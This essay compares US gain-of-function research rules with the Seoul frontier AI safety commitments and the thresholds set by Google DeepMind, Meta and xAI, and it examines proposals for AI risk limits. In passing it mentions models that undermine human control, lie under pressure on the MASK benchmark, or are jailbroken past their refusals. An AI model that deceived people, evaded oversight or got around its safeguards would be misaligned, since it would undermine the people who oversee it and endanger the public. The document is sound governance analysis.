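In October 2022 a team at Boston University led by the virologist Mohsan Saeed posted a study of why the Omicron variant of the Covid virus caused milder disease. The team made a hybrid virus, or chimera, by combining Omicron's spike protein, which lets the virus enter cells, with the rest of an early strain. They tested it in mice that are unusually susceptible to Covid. Eight of the ten mice infected with the hybrid died or had to be killed, compared with all six infected with the early strain, according to Scientific American's *Which COVID Studies Pose a Biohazard?*.

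The Daily Mail ran a headline about a "new deadly Covid strain with an 80 percent kill rate". Emily Erbelding, an official at NIH's infectious disease institute, said her agency would have wanted to discuss the plans beforehand. She said the institute could have sent the work to the department for review if it met the P3CO definition (The Hill's *NIH looking into Boston University's COVID-19 research*). The university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the experiments.

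Part of the dispute was over who funded the work, because P3CO applied only to research that the department funded. The university said that it had paid for the experiments itself, but the paper acknowledged five NIH grants. Lauer (2022), an NIH deputy director, gave the university five days to explain why. The Brink's *BU Responses to NIH Funding Clarification Request* reports that the university replied that it had funded the study and that the researchers would correct the citations. The university had said earlier that federal money helped to develop tools and platforms used in the work, which raises the question of how much federal support a project can have before the rule applies.

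People also disagreed about whether the virus was enhanced. The university denied that the work was gain-of-function research (CIDRAP's *Lab-made SARS-CoV-2 study prompts gain-of-function questions*). The hybrid killed a smaller share of the mice than the early strain did, but it was much more dangerous to them than Omicron, which usually causes mild disease. P3CO's definition doesn't specify which parent to use as the baseline. The comparison with the early strain was also statistically weak. Two of the sixteen mice survived, and if the two viruses were equally lethal, both survivors would be in the hybrid's group of ten by chance about 38 percent of the time.

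The mouse results could not settle whether the trigger applied, because "reasonably anticipated" refers to what people could have expected before the experiment. Syra Madad, a member of the federal advisory board, thought the work appeared to meet the criteria for review. Jesse Bloom, a virologist, considered it fairly low-risk, since people had already spread variants that had evolved far beyond both parent viruses. These views are compatible, because a study can need review and still pass it. Several scientists told Zimmer and Mueller that the panel would probably have approved this study.

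Researchers at the FDA, which had to follow P3CO, had done a similar study. The agency decided that the study fell outside the rule, partly because its scientists "set out to understand how the virus works" rather than to make it more potent. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said that any research that could be expected to enhance such a pathogen needed review. His reading fits the text better, because the definition depends on expected results, not on motive. Exempting research done with good intentions would also leave almost no research subject to review.

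By contrast, a team at the Texas Biomedical Research Institute asked NIH's infectious disease institute, which was already funding it, before doing nearly identical experiments. The funder agreed on condition that the scientists stop and report quickly if the changes made the virus significantly more harmful to animals or better at multiplying in cells. This condition did not depend on anyone predicting the result correctly, but it applied only after the scientists had made the virus.

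In January 2023 GAO found that HHS's P3CO framework gave agencies no standard for interpreting "reasonably anticipated". GAO wrote that the phrase "allows for subjective interpretation", as quoted in The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. It recommended that HHS write a standard, but HHS had not done so by December 2025, according to GAO.

Vagueness also made some scientists too cautious. In a Nature report reprinted by Scientific American, David Ho, a virologist at Columbia University, said he had scaled back a study of how the Covid virus evolves to resist antibody drugs. He also decided not to publish the findings because he worried about how officials would react. The study had identified mutations that later appeared in circulating variants.

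### From review to a funding ban

The government replaced P3CO and the older dual-use rules with a single policy in May 2024. For dual-use research, the policy paired a longer list of agents with a list of worrying experimental outcomes. It still defined "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" by their properties, but no longer required them to be highly virulent, so a virus that spreads widely and causes moderate disease could now qualify. This change addressed a criticism that Covid had made obvious. Covid kills a far smaller share of the people it infects than Ebola does, but it infects so many that it has killed millions.

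This policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* quotes the order's definition, which covers research on a disease-causing agent or toxin that involves "enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility" and could cause "significant societal consequences". NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Critics cited in the article objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

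The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026. It defines dangerous gain-of-function research as research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". In general terms, the outcomes are making an agent more harmful, able to defeat immunity or vaccines, resistant to treatment or detection, better at spreading or surviving, or able to infect new hosts; making a host population more susceptible; and bringing back an extinct agent. The federal government will not fund such research.

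The seven outcomes are almost the same as a list in P3CO, where they were reasons for the review panel to take "extra care". The 2026 policy uses them to define what the government will not fund. P3CO's version of the item on immunity applied only to work "without clinical or agricultural justification", and the new policy leaves those words out. According to a footnote, benefits for medical countermeasures should be weighed against the possible harm, but the policy does not explain how to do this when the research is banned.

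If an experiment "could potentially result" in one of the outcomes, and the consequences could be serious enough, a new independent body must check that it does not meet the definition of banned research. The policy partly meets the standard that GAO wanted by defining a potential outcome as one that relevant experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely". But it does not quantify either a non-trivial likelihood or a substantial risk, and the difference between them can determine whether a project is reviewed or refused.

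The American policy only partly fits its own description as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". Its definition considers how likely an experiment is to produce a dangerous organism and how much damage the organism could do, but better containment does not make a banned experiment eligible. A mitigation plan has to change the experiment so that no banned research takes place. The trigger is therefore closer to a hazard rule that includes a forecast of what the experiment will produce. WHO's method, by contrast, assesses the laboratory and its staff as well as the organism, and can allow very dangerous work under maximum containment.

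Scientists must attest in writing whether their proposals meet the definitions, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. If funded work unexpectedly appears to meet the definition of banned research, they must stop and notify the funder within 24 hours. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such work can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. A scientist in doubt therefore has good reason to declare a project or avoid it. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of stricter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls, said the policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice.

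Agencies had until mid-October 2026 to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance to universities. Other deadlines run to January 2027. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system is in place. The Select Agent rules remain in force alongside the new policy.

### Names and properties compared

A list can include only what regulators have thought of, so a new virus or a hybrid of two familiar ones is not covered until someone amends the list, which can take years. Whether a list covers a pathogen can depend more on its name or strain than on how dangerous it is. The Boston hybrid, for example, matched no entry, whatever its risk. Lists can also cover too much, as regulators acknowledged when they removed *Brucella*, and an entry gives little indication of whether an experiment on the listed organism is routine or reckless.

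A definition based on properties covers new organisms as soon as someone proposes to make them. Unlike a list of names, it can also treat two experiments on the same virus differently. The 2026 policy still names one example in a footnote, "mirror organisms", which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. Reviewers therefore don't have to argue over whether these count, and similar examples could clarify other parts of the definition.

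The drawback of reviewing an experiment in advance is that someone must predict the properties of an organism that does not yet exist. The scientist who wants to do the experiment makes the first judgement, and is usually the person who knows most about it. Outsiders can check the reasoning but have no organism to measure. Under the Select Agent rules, by contrast, a laboratory test can correct a mistake about what a freezer holds.

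The rules differ in how much research they cover, as well as in how they identify danger. Select Agent rules bind anyone who holds a listed organism. P3CO applied only to research funded by HHS, and the 2026 policy still applies mainly through federal funding, although universities that receive it must also report relevant privately funded work. During the Boston dispute, Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, argued that recommendations would achieve nothing unless the government turned them into regulations with the force of law. Such regulations would have made it irrelevant who paid for the hybrid, but would not have settled whether it was enhanced.

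Like definitions that identify viruses by their properties, AI capability thresholds identify models by what they can do, because a list of named models would be out of date within months. AI developers have an advantage over virologists because they can measure a finished model's abilities before releasing it. A virologist has to make an altered virus in order to measure it, and by then the hazard exists. The developers' advantage shrinks if a model could do harm during training or testing, because they would then have to choose safeguards based on a forecast of its abilities. They would need a clearer standard for that forecast than "reasonably anticipated".

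## The Seoul pledge to set thresholds for intolerable risk

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to decide in advance when the danger from a model would be too great to accept. Under their pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each company could choose its own kind of threshold. Google DeepMind chose levels of capability, Meta chose catastrophic outcomes a model might help cause, and xAI chose scores on tests of how its models behave. All three revised their thresholds in the first half of 2026, and xAI removed the numbers from its own.

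### What the companies promised

The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu in China. Under the UK government's voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set out "thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system" would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. The company also had to explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations.

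Each signatory pledged to continue developing or releasing a model only if it judged that the residual risk would stay below its thresholds. It promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below them.

A note at the end allows companies to define thresholds by "model capabilities, estimates of risk, implemented safeguards, deployment contexts" or other relevant factors. A company could therefore comply with a capability trigger, a risk trigger or a mixture. The note adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it doesn't specify who should be able to do so.

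Companies that use this freedom to set capability thresholds need a second standard for judging whether the residual risk is low enough, because a filter can lower the risk from a model without changing what the model can do. A company that instead sets a limit on estimated risk could compare the residual risk with that limit, provided it could estimate the risk.

A day after the companies' pledge, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to identify levels of risk that would be severe without safeguards and to define model capabilities that could pose severe risks. Their examples of such capabilities included the ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons and the ability to evade human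 oversight. But they promised no particular limit and hoped only to have proposals ready before the French summit. They also wrote of "severe" risks, while the companies wrote of "intolerable" ones. People tolerate some severe risks, such as those of flying, because accidents are rare and the benefits are large, so defining severity would still have left the companies to decide what was tolerable.

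### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Google DeepMind published its first framework four days before the Seoul pledge and has kept the same basic design. The framework identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and sets "critical capability levels" at the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. In the current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if, in the company's reference scenarios, it helps people with modest or moderate resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". It reaches the cyber level if it provides enough uplift with high-impact attacks to produce the same result. The framework also includes an exploratory level for models that can systematically manipulate people in high-stakes situations.

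These capability levels already refer to risk because they mention expected harm. But the framework gives no figure for how much additional harm counts or what scale of harm is severe. Testers can measure whether a model helps people with the tasks an attack requires, but someone at the company has to judge whether that help adds severe expected harm.

Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the critical levels, to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses an alert threshold, the company may change the threshold if it judges that the risk is still acceptable and the critical level still distant. This is sensible if the original test turned out to be too easy, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the company was correcting the test or moving a limit that had become inconvenient.

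The April 2026 revision introduced two "tracked capability levels", which trigger a lighter process at a lower level of danger. One concerns a model's ability to undermine human control. The other covers weapons attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, supports the earlier trigger but criticises the framework for not explaining the difference between significant and severe harm. Two people assessing a model could therefore agree on its capabilities but place it at different levels.

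Google DeepMind can still release a model that reaches a critical level, but it must first judge that safeguards have reduced the residual risk to an "acceptable level". It makes this judgment with the help of a safety case, a reasoned argument that the severe risks are acceptably low. It may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it will offer the model, how often people have attempted similar harm, and what other public models can do. Google DeepMind reasons that releasing its model probably adds little risk if a rival's model is equally capable and has few safeguards.

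The baseline therefore changes between the two decisions. When the company decides whether a model has reached a level, it compares the world with the model to a world without generative AI. When it decides whether to release the model, it can compare it with rival models. Koessler and colleagues' objection about marginal risk applies to this second comparison, since each company could excuse its own release by pointing to the others. The company does not set a maximum probability of harm at either stage, and it acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

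### Meta's catastrophic outcomes

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) started from a list of catastrophic outcomes to prevent, such as a fully automated break-in to a well-defended corporate network, or the spread of known chemical and biological weapons to people with little or moderate skill. For each outcome, it described one or more threat scenarios, each covering an essential part of the path to the catastrophe that testers could simulate. Meta argued that capabilities will change as the technology develops, while the outcomes worth preventing will mostly stay the same. It also wanted to avoid overstating a model's risk just because the model had a particular capability.

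Meta's most serious threshold applied to a model that would "uniquely enable the execution of at least one of the threat scenarios" and whose risk Meta could not mitigate. Meta reasoned that if a model did not uniquely enable an essential step, that step would remain an obstacle to an attacker. This does not follow when several tools can each get the attacker past the step. For example, if two companies' models could each guide someone through the same scenario, neither would uniquely enable it.

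The next threshold down did not clearly close this gap. It covered models that gave significant uplift but did not enable any of the scenarios. Read literally, neither definition covered a model that enabled a scenario but was not the only one to do so. Meta could have interpreted the rules more sensibly, but outsiders could not have relied on it to do so.

Meta replaced the framework in April 2026, announcing the new version in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* mostly replaces "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute".

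| Threshold | 2025 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Model would uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate this: stop development | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or release could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate this: continue only with sufficient safeguards |
| High | Model gives significant uplift but does not enable a scenario: do not release | Release could substantially contribute to a scenario: release only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
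| Moderate | No significant uplift: release | No substantial contribution to any scenario: release |

The new wording should cover more models, since a model can contribute substantially to an attack without being the only tool that makes it possible. Meta also changed its test for which outcomes belong in the framework. In 2025 an outcome counted only if nobody could bring it about with existing tools and resources, which might have included other companies' AI. The 2026 test is based on what people could do with existing tools but "without access to general-purpose AI", so a rival's dangerous model no longer excludes an outcome. The main cyber scenario now involves targets with typical security for their kind instead of state-of-the-art defences.

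Meta's stated responses became less categorical at the same time. "Stop development" became "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". The practical change may be small, because the 2025 version also called for staff to look for safeguards that would reduce the risk to moderate. But the new rule for critical models permits further development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta does not quantify those levels.

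Uplift is also hard to measure. In a footnote to the 2025 version, Meta wrote that the science of evaluation was not yet robust enough to provide definitive quantitative metrics for it, and that senior decision-makers would approve the final assessment. In the 2026 version, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign each model's threshold before safeguards are applied. Meta also promises to publish its test results and reasons for release, subject to redactions. Outsiders can use these reports to challenge Meta's reasoning, but there may be no agreed measure of a "substantial" contribution to settle the dispute.

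### xAI's benchmark limits

xAI promised "quantitative thresholds" in xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published that August. The limits in the December version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), were exact. To release a system, xAI required an "answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries" in biology and chemistry. It had developed the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. For the risk of losing control of a model, it required a "dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

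The first limit measures how reliably the system refuses, which is a safeguard, and the second measures a propensity. Neither measures what a model can do or how likely it is to cause harm. The Seoul note permits both limits. Their advantage is that anyone who knows a model's score knows whether it passed.

A system that passed could still be considerably dangerous. One that answered one restricted query in twenty-one would pass, but a user could keep rephrasing a question. Assuming for illustration that the system answers 5 percent of attempts at random, fourteen attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one answer. An attacker might need many answers or only one, and the same limit applies in either case. A model could also pass while lying in 49 percent of the MASK tests.

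The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that xAI did not say whether the limit on restricted queries applied to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. It also criticised how xAI applied the honesty limit to its coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. xAI had written that the model's MASK results were not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The post noted that the limit had no exception for coding models, and an exact limit does not bind xAI if it can decide afterwards which models the limit covers.

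Results can also differ greatly between tests of refusal. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the model complied with almost none of the harmful requests in ordinary chat and with 1 or 2 percent when users attempted jailbreaks, depending on the configuration. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks as an agent, it violated the rules 30 percent of the time. The one-in-twenty limit covered only biology and chemistry queries, so this result did not breach it, but a company that chose AgentHarm for its threshold would have judged the model very differently.

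xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, no longer includes the numerical limits. xAI now commits to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each major risk and to proceeding only if the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. This is closer in form to a risk threshold, but the framework does not state what probability is acceptable, and the final decision rests on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The earlier limits were poor measures of danger, but an outsider with access to the tests could have checked whether xAI met them. The new criteria cover more of what matters but are much harder to check.

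### Who published a framework

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has tracked compliance with the pledge. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reported that four more companies had joined the original sixteen and that twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. Ten of the twelve were original signatories, and the other two were the chipmaker Nvidia and Magic, a coding start-up.

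METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers the other eight. Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, 01.AI and Minimax had not published a framework. IBM had summarised its existing practices but had not produced a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices. The list still uses the name xAI's framework had before December 2025, so some of these companies may have published one since.

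Publishing a framework did not necessarily fulfil the pledge. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, concluded shortly after the deadline that most of the sixteen companies had not fully met it. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, all except those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. Only eight set conditions for halting development, although the Seoul text covers development as well as release. METR cautions that it may have missed some elements, and a company might keep relevant rules in another document.

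It is harder to find a framework that states how likely a catastrophe may be before the company considers the risk intolerable. None of the nine general threshold statements that METR quotes includes a probability of harm, and its table of common elements has no row for one. Bengio and colleagues found much the same in February 2026. This had not clearly improved by July, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks that "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". That criticism is broader, because a quantitative threshold can be a test score. xAI's thresholds were test scores, and they did not indicate how likely a catastrophe would be.

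### How much risk is intolerable

The main criticism of capability levels is that they specify when a company should add safeguards but not how much risk may remain afterwards. Two companies could use the same bioweapons threshold and install similar filters, yet one might accept a one-in-a-hundred chance each year that its model contributes to a mass-casualty attack, and the other only one in a million. Both could truthfully write that they had reduced the risk to a level they considered acceptable, and a reader could not tell which company had accepted more risk.

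METR notes that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. Critics often take their standards from older industries. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, partly adapted from nuclear power, aviation and finance, on the grounds that people may expect AI companies to provide similar assurance.

To help signatories set thresholds, Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They proposed thresholds for some of the risks in eight categories: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, model autonomy, persuasion, deception, toxicity, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. They advised companies to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds, because evidence is limited and models change quickly,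 and to leave a margin of safety. They also recommended comparing each model with a suitable baseline to distinguish minimal from substantial increases in risk, and considering both the likelihood and the severity of an outcome when deciding what is intolerable.

The Berkeley approach uses capability tests as evidence about risk, so a company can use both capability and risk thresholds. It also addresses a much wider range of harms than the catastrophes that most frameworks cover. That breadth makes a single method harder to apply, because a company can observe discrimination in a model's everyday use but has to set a limit for bioweapons before anyone has used the model to make them.

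The industry has mostly defended thresholds as practical decision-making tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes them as a way to determine when a developer needs further assessments or safeguards, and when it should pause or restrict development. A threshold can serve these purposes without specifying a probability. Microsoft, in a passage that METR quotes, prefers qualitative capability thresholds because they offer flexibility while understanding of risk assessment is "nascent and evolving".

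This defence is strongest against a demand for precise estimates, because nobody yet has the data to make them. But companies pledged in Seoul to decide which risks they would not tolerate, and that decision depends on values as well as measurement. A company can set a limit while admitting that it can only roughly estimate its model's risk. Outsiders could then debate whether the limit is too high, even if they could not yet check whether the company had stayed within it.

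## The proposal to derive capability thresholds from a risk limit

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed that companies use risk thresholds, which limit how much risk is acceptable, to help set capability thresholds. The risk thresholds would give companies' decisions a principled basis. Companies would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. Ideally, regulators would set the risk thresholds, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

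### Direct and indirect use

To use a risk limit directly, a company estimates the risk of a planned release and compares the estimate with the limit. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the company adds safeguards and estimates again. Other industries most often use risk limits this way, and many have two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce. If the risk is between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

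In indirect use, the company estimates risk before there is an AI model to test. It chooses a limit and builds a risk model, a map of the steps from a capability to harm. It then works backwards to find the capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. When the AI model is ready, testers only have to check whether it has reached the threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* suggests building the risk model as a Bayesian network, a diagram that links the probability of each event to the events it depends on.

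Whoever sets the limit also has to define the period and the categories of risk it covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit AI companies' business cycle, but it would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. The total risk allowed also depends on how many categories have their own limit. American regulators used to limit the risk from each of three hazards of a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast) to 30 in a million. They later replaced these limits with a combined one of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. An AI company that split one category of risk into three and kept the old limit for each would be accepting three times as much risk.

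### The case for a risk limit

Koessler and colleagues give five arguments for risk limits. The main one is that a risk limit directly concerns harm to society, while compute and capability are only proxies for that harm.

Risk limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons can also be set in the same unit, such as expected deaths. A company that sets its capability thresholds separately might unknowingly accept far more risk in one area than in the other, and spend its safety budget in the wrong place. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would reveal this mismatch. They also argue that a limit attaches a consequence to the estimate, so a company cannot commission an estimate and then ignore it. Choosing the limit in advance also discourages a company from rationalising whatever risk it finds.

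The fifth argument is that if the law sets the acceptable risk and lets developers choose their safeguards, it does not lock in today's methods, and developers have a reason to look for cheaper and better ones. But regulators then have to check each company's estimates, and may have to produce their own.

### The case against

The most serious objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably.

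Another objection is that general-purpose AI, like electricity, has countless uses that its makers cannot foresee and are not responsible for preventing. Koessler and colleagues reply that the same difficulty arises in criminal law and the law on compensation for injuries, where causing a harm is not always enough to make someone liable for it. A regulator can specify which harms count. The case for including a harm is strongest when a single event could be very destructive and no other company built the product that caused it.

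A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates of risk. Regulators could check the estimates or require companies to use outside assessors. They could also have different people estimate different steps, so that no single assessor controls the total. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps with planning and another how much it helps with obtaining materials.

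Choosing an acceptable level of risk means deciding how much to value a human life and future generations, and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, regulators in older industries accept yearly probabilities ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues respond that AI companies already make this choice implicitly whenever they release a model.

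The objections about general-purpose technology and values also apply to capability thresholds, because anyone who sets one has to decide which harms matter and how much risk to accept. The problems with estimates are specific to risk limits. The hybrid scheme moves the estimate away from the time of the release decision, when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest, but the capability threshold is still only as reliable as that estimate.

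### Informing a decision without settling it

Because the estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want a risk limit to inform decisions without determining them. A company setting a capability threshold should also consult experts and follow principles of safe design, such as having more than one barrier against each failure. It might keep a threshold that the estimates suggest is too lax, because the capability has large benefits or because it has good reasons to distrust the estimates. When a company is deciding whether to release a model, a risk estimate above the limit could oblige it to commission more tests, or to notify its board or a regulator with the power to veto the release. Koessler and colleagues would keep this direct check alongside the capability thresholds in case those are wrong or out of date. They would give risk limits more weight as estimates improve.

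American nuclear regulation offers a precedent. In 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, an advisory committee urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consider setting numerical safety goals. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the committee accepted that decisions would often rest mainly or entirely on engineering judgement, but thought that numbers could be useful benchmarks for that judgement. Its 1980 proposal combined limits on the risk of death with limits on how often a reactor could enter a dangerous state, such as its fuel melting.

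NRC later adopted goals of this second kind as proxies for its health goals. The goal for damage to a reactor's core is one in 10,000 per reactor-year (NRC 1997). EPRI, the power industry's research institute, gives the goal for a large early release of radiation as one in 100,000 a year and says the proxies leave some margin of safety. The Commission told its staff to use the safety goals in developing general rules, and "not to make specific licensing decisions" (NRC policy quoted in a later staff paper). Like a capability threshold, core damage is an intermediate condition that is easier to analyse than deaths among the public. But engineers can estimate the probability of core damage from decades of operating experience, whereas a capability test gives no probability of harm.

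### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a regulator allows an AI model to add at most 0.01 successful attacks of a certain kind a year, or one a century. Five groups each attempt such an attack once a year, and without the model each attempt has a 0.2 percent chance of success. Assume for simplicity that all successful attacks do the same amount of harm. The number of attacks the model adds is then

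A = N × (P − B)

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the success rate with the model and B the success rate without it. Experts estimate P for three levels of capability, from 1 to 3.

| Capability level | Success rate | Attacks added by five groups | Share safeguards must remove | Attacks added by two groups | Share safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.005 | None | 0.002 | None |
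| 2 | 0.5% | 0.015 | One third | 0.006 | None |
| 3 | 1.2% | 0.05 | 80% | 0.02 | Half |

With five groups, a level 1 model stays within the limit and a level 2 model exceeds it, so the trigger belongs at level 2. At that level, safeguards must remove a third of the added risk. At level 3 they must remove 80 percent, so that the model can in effect help only one of the five groups.

The calculation also puts a number on "meaningful uplift", a term that companies tend to leave vague. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises thresholds based on this term because nobody has quantified it. In the example, uplift is meaningful when it exceeds 0.2 percentage points, which is the limit divided by the number of attempts.

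If only two groups are active, that figure rises to 0.5 percentage points and the trigger moves to level 3, even though the model's abilities have not changed. A mistake about the number of groups or the success rates could put the trigger at the wrong level. If experts estimate the success rate at level 1 to be between 0.25 and 0.6 percent, a level 1 model adds between 0.0025 and 0.02 attacks, and nobody can tell whether it exceeds the limit.

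The risk model may also be incomplete. The calculation assumes that the same groups would attempt an attack with or without the AI model. If a level 1 model encouraged five more groups to try, ten attempts at 0.3 percent would produce 0.03 attacks a year, compared with 0.01 before. That increase of 0.02 is twice the limit, even though level 1 is safe according to the table.

### Why a derived threshold goes out of date

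The hybrid scheme accounts for outside conditions, such as the number of attackers, but only when someone sets the threshold. If the number of active groups later rises from two to five, a trigger at level 3 becomes too high, and no test of the model will reveal this.

The baseline can change as well. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls the unnoticed build-up of small increases in risk a "boiling frog" dynamic. In the invented example, suppose that each new model raises the success rate by 0.15 percentage points over the previous one. Each adds 0.0075 attacks a year, which is within the limit. After seven models the success rate is 1.25 percent, and together they have added more than five times the permitted amount without ever activating the trigger. Measuring every model against the original 0.2 percent would avoid this, but it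 would hold a developer responsible for risk that its competitors had already created.

Nuclear regulators have had a similar problem with rules written for one technology. Most American requirements grew out of experience with large water-cooled reactors, and White (2024) notes in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* that many may not suit newer designs. NRC staff proposed requiring applicants for new reactors to show that they met the health goals themselves. The commissioners rejected this, and one suggested letting each applicant propose and justify its own measure of risk. That would make the rules more adaptable but give regulators more to check.

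For AI, a remedy is to repeat the calculation regularly. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, reports criticism that company frameworks have no clear procedure for updates. He proposes linking the frameworks to safety cases, so that a developer uses what it learns from arguing that one model is safe to revise its thresholds for the next. Frequent revision also gives a company more chances to loosen its thresholds, so it should publish which input changed and why.

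### Pairing capabilities with safeguards

The last column for each case in the table shows that a developer needs to know how well its safeguards must work, as well as what triggers them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) builds its scheme around two paired indicators. A key risk indicator measures danger, usually by a model's performance on certain tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, such as by how often users get around them. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching target.

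Campos and colleagues' own illustration, also fictional, uses Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. If a model scores 60 percent on Cybench, the developer must protect it at security level 3 to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent. To find real figures, they suggest surveying experts about which tasks a model would have to perform to raise a criminal group's chance of success by a given amount. Those tasks could then form a test whose scores have a known real-world meaning. Researchers have begun to collect such estimates.

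Choosing any two of the capability threshold, the safeguard target and the acceptable risk fixes the third. In the invented example, a limit of 0.01 attacks and a level 3 model require safeguards that remove 80 percent of the added risk. If the best available safeguards remove only 60 percent, the model would still add 0.02 attacks. Campos and colleagues would then require the developer to halt development until it had better safeguards. With its existing safeguards, the developer could stay within the limit only by offering a model that raised the success rate to 0.7 percent or less. They expect that capability will usually have to be limited in this way for the worst risks, because developers have few safeguards against them and can mostly vary only the model's capability.

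This scheme addresses some of the weaknesses of a capability threshold used alone. It includes external risk indicators, such as a rise in criminals' use of AI, which could show a developer that the number of attackers had changed. Developers can also do most of the work before training, and use forecasts of a model's performance to prepare safeguards in time.

The indicators are still proxies, and each can fail. A filter that blocks 80 percent of harmful requests stops fewer than 80 percent of the groups if they can keep rephrasing their requests. A test can also become too easy. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench as an indicator in 2026 because models were already scoring about 93 percent. A score that most leading models exceed no longer helps a developer decide which of them need stronger protection.

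### Whether the limit would change anything

One objection to the proposal is that companies had capability thresholds before they had risk limits. A company could keep its existing thresholds, look for a risk limit and assumptions that produce them, and present the result as a derivation, even though the limit had not determined the thresholds. In the invented example, a company that preferred not to act until level 3 would only have to assume two active groups instead of five, and an outsider might find either number plausible. Koessler and colleagues make it even easier to keep existing thresholds, because they allow a company to keep one that fails the calculation if the benefits seem large enough.

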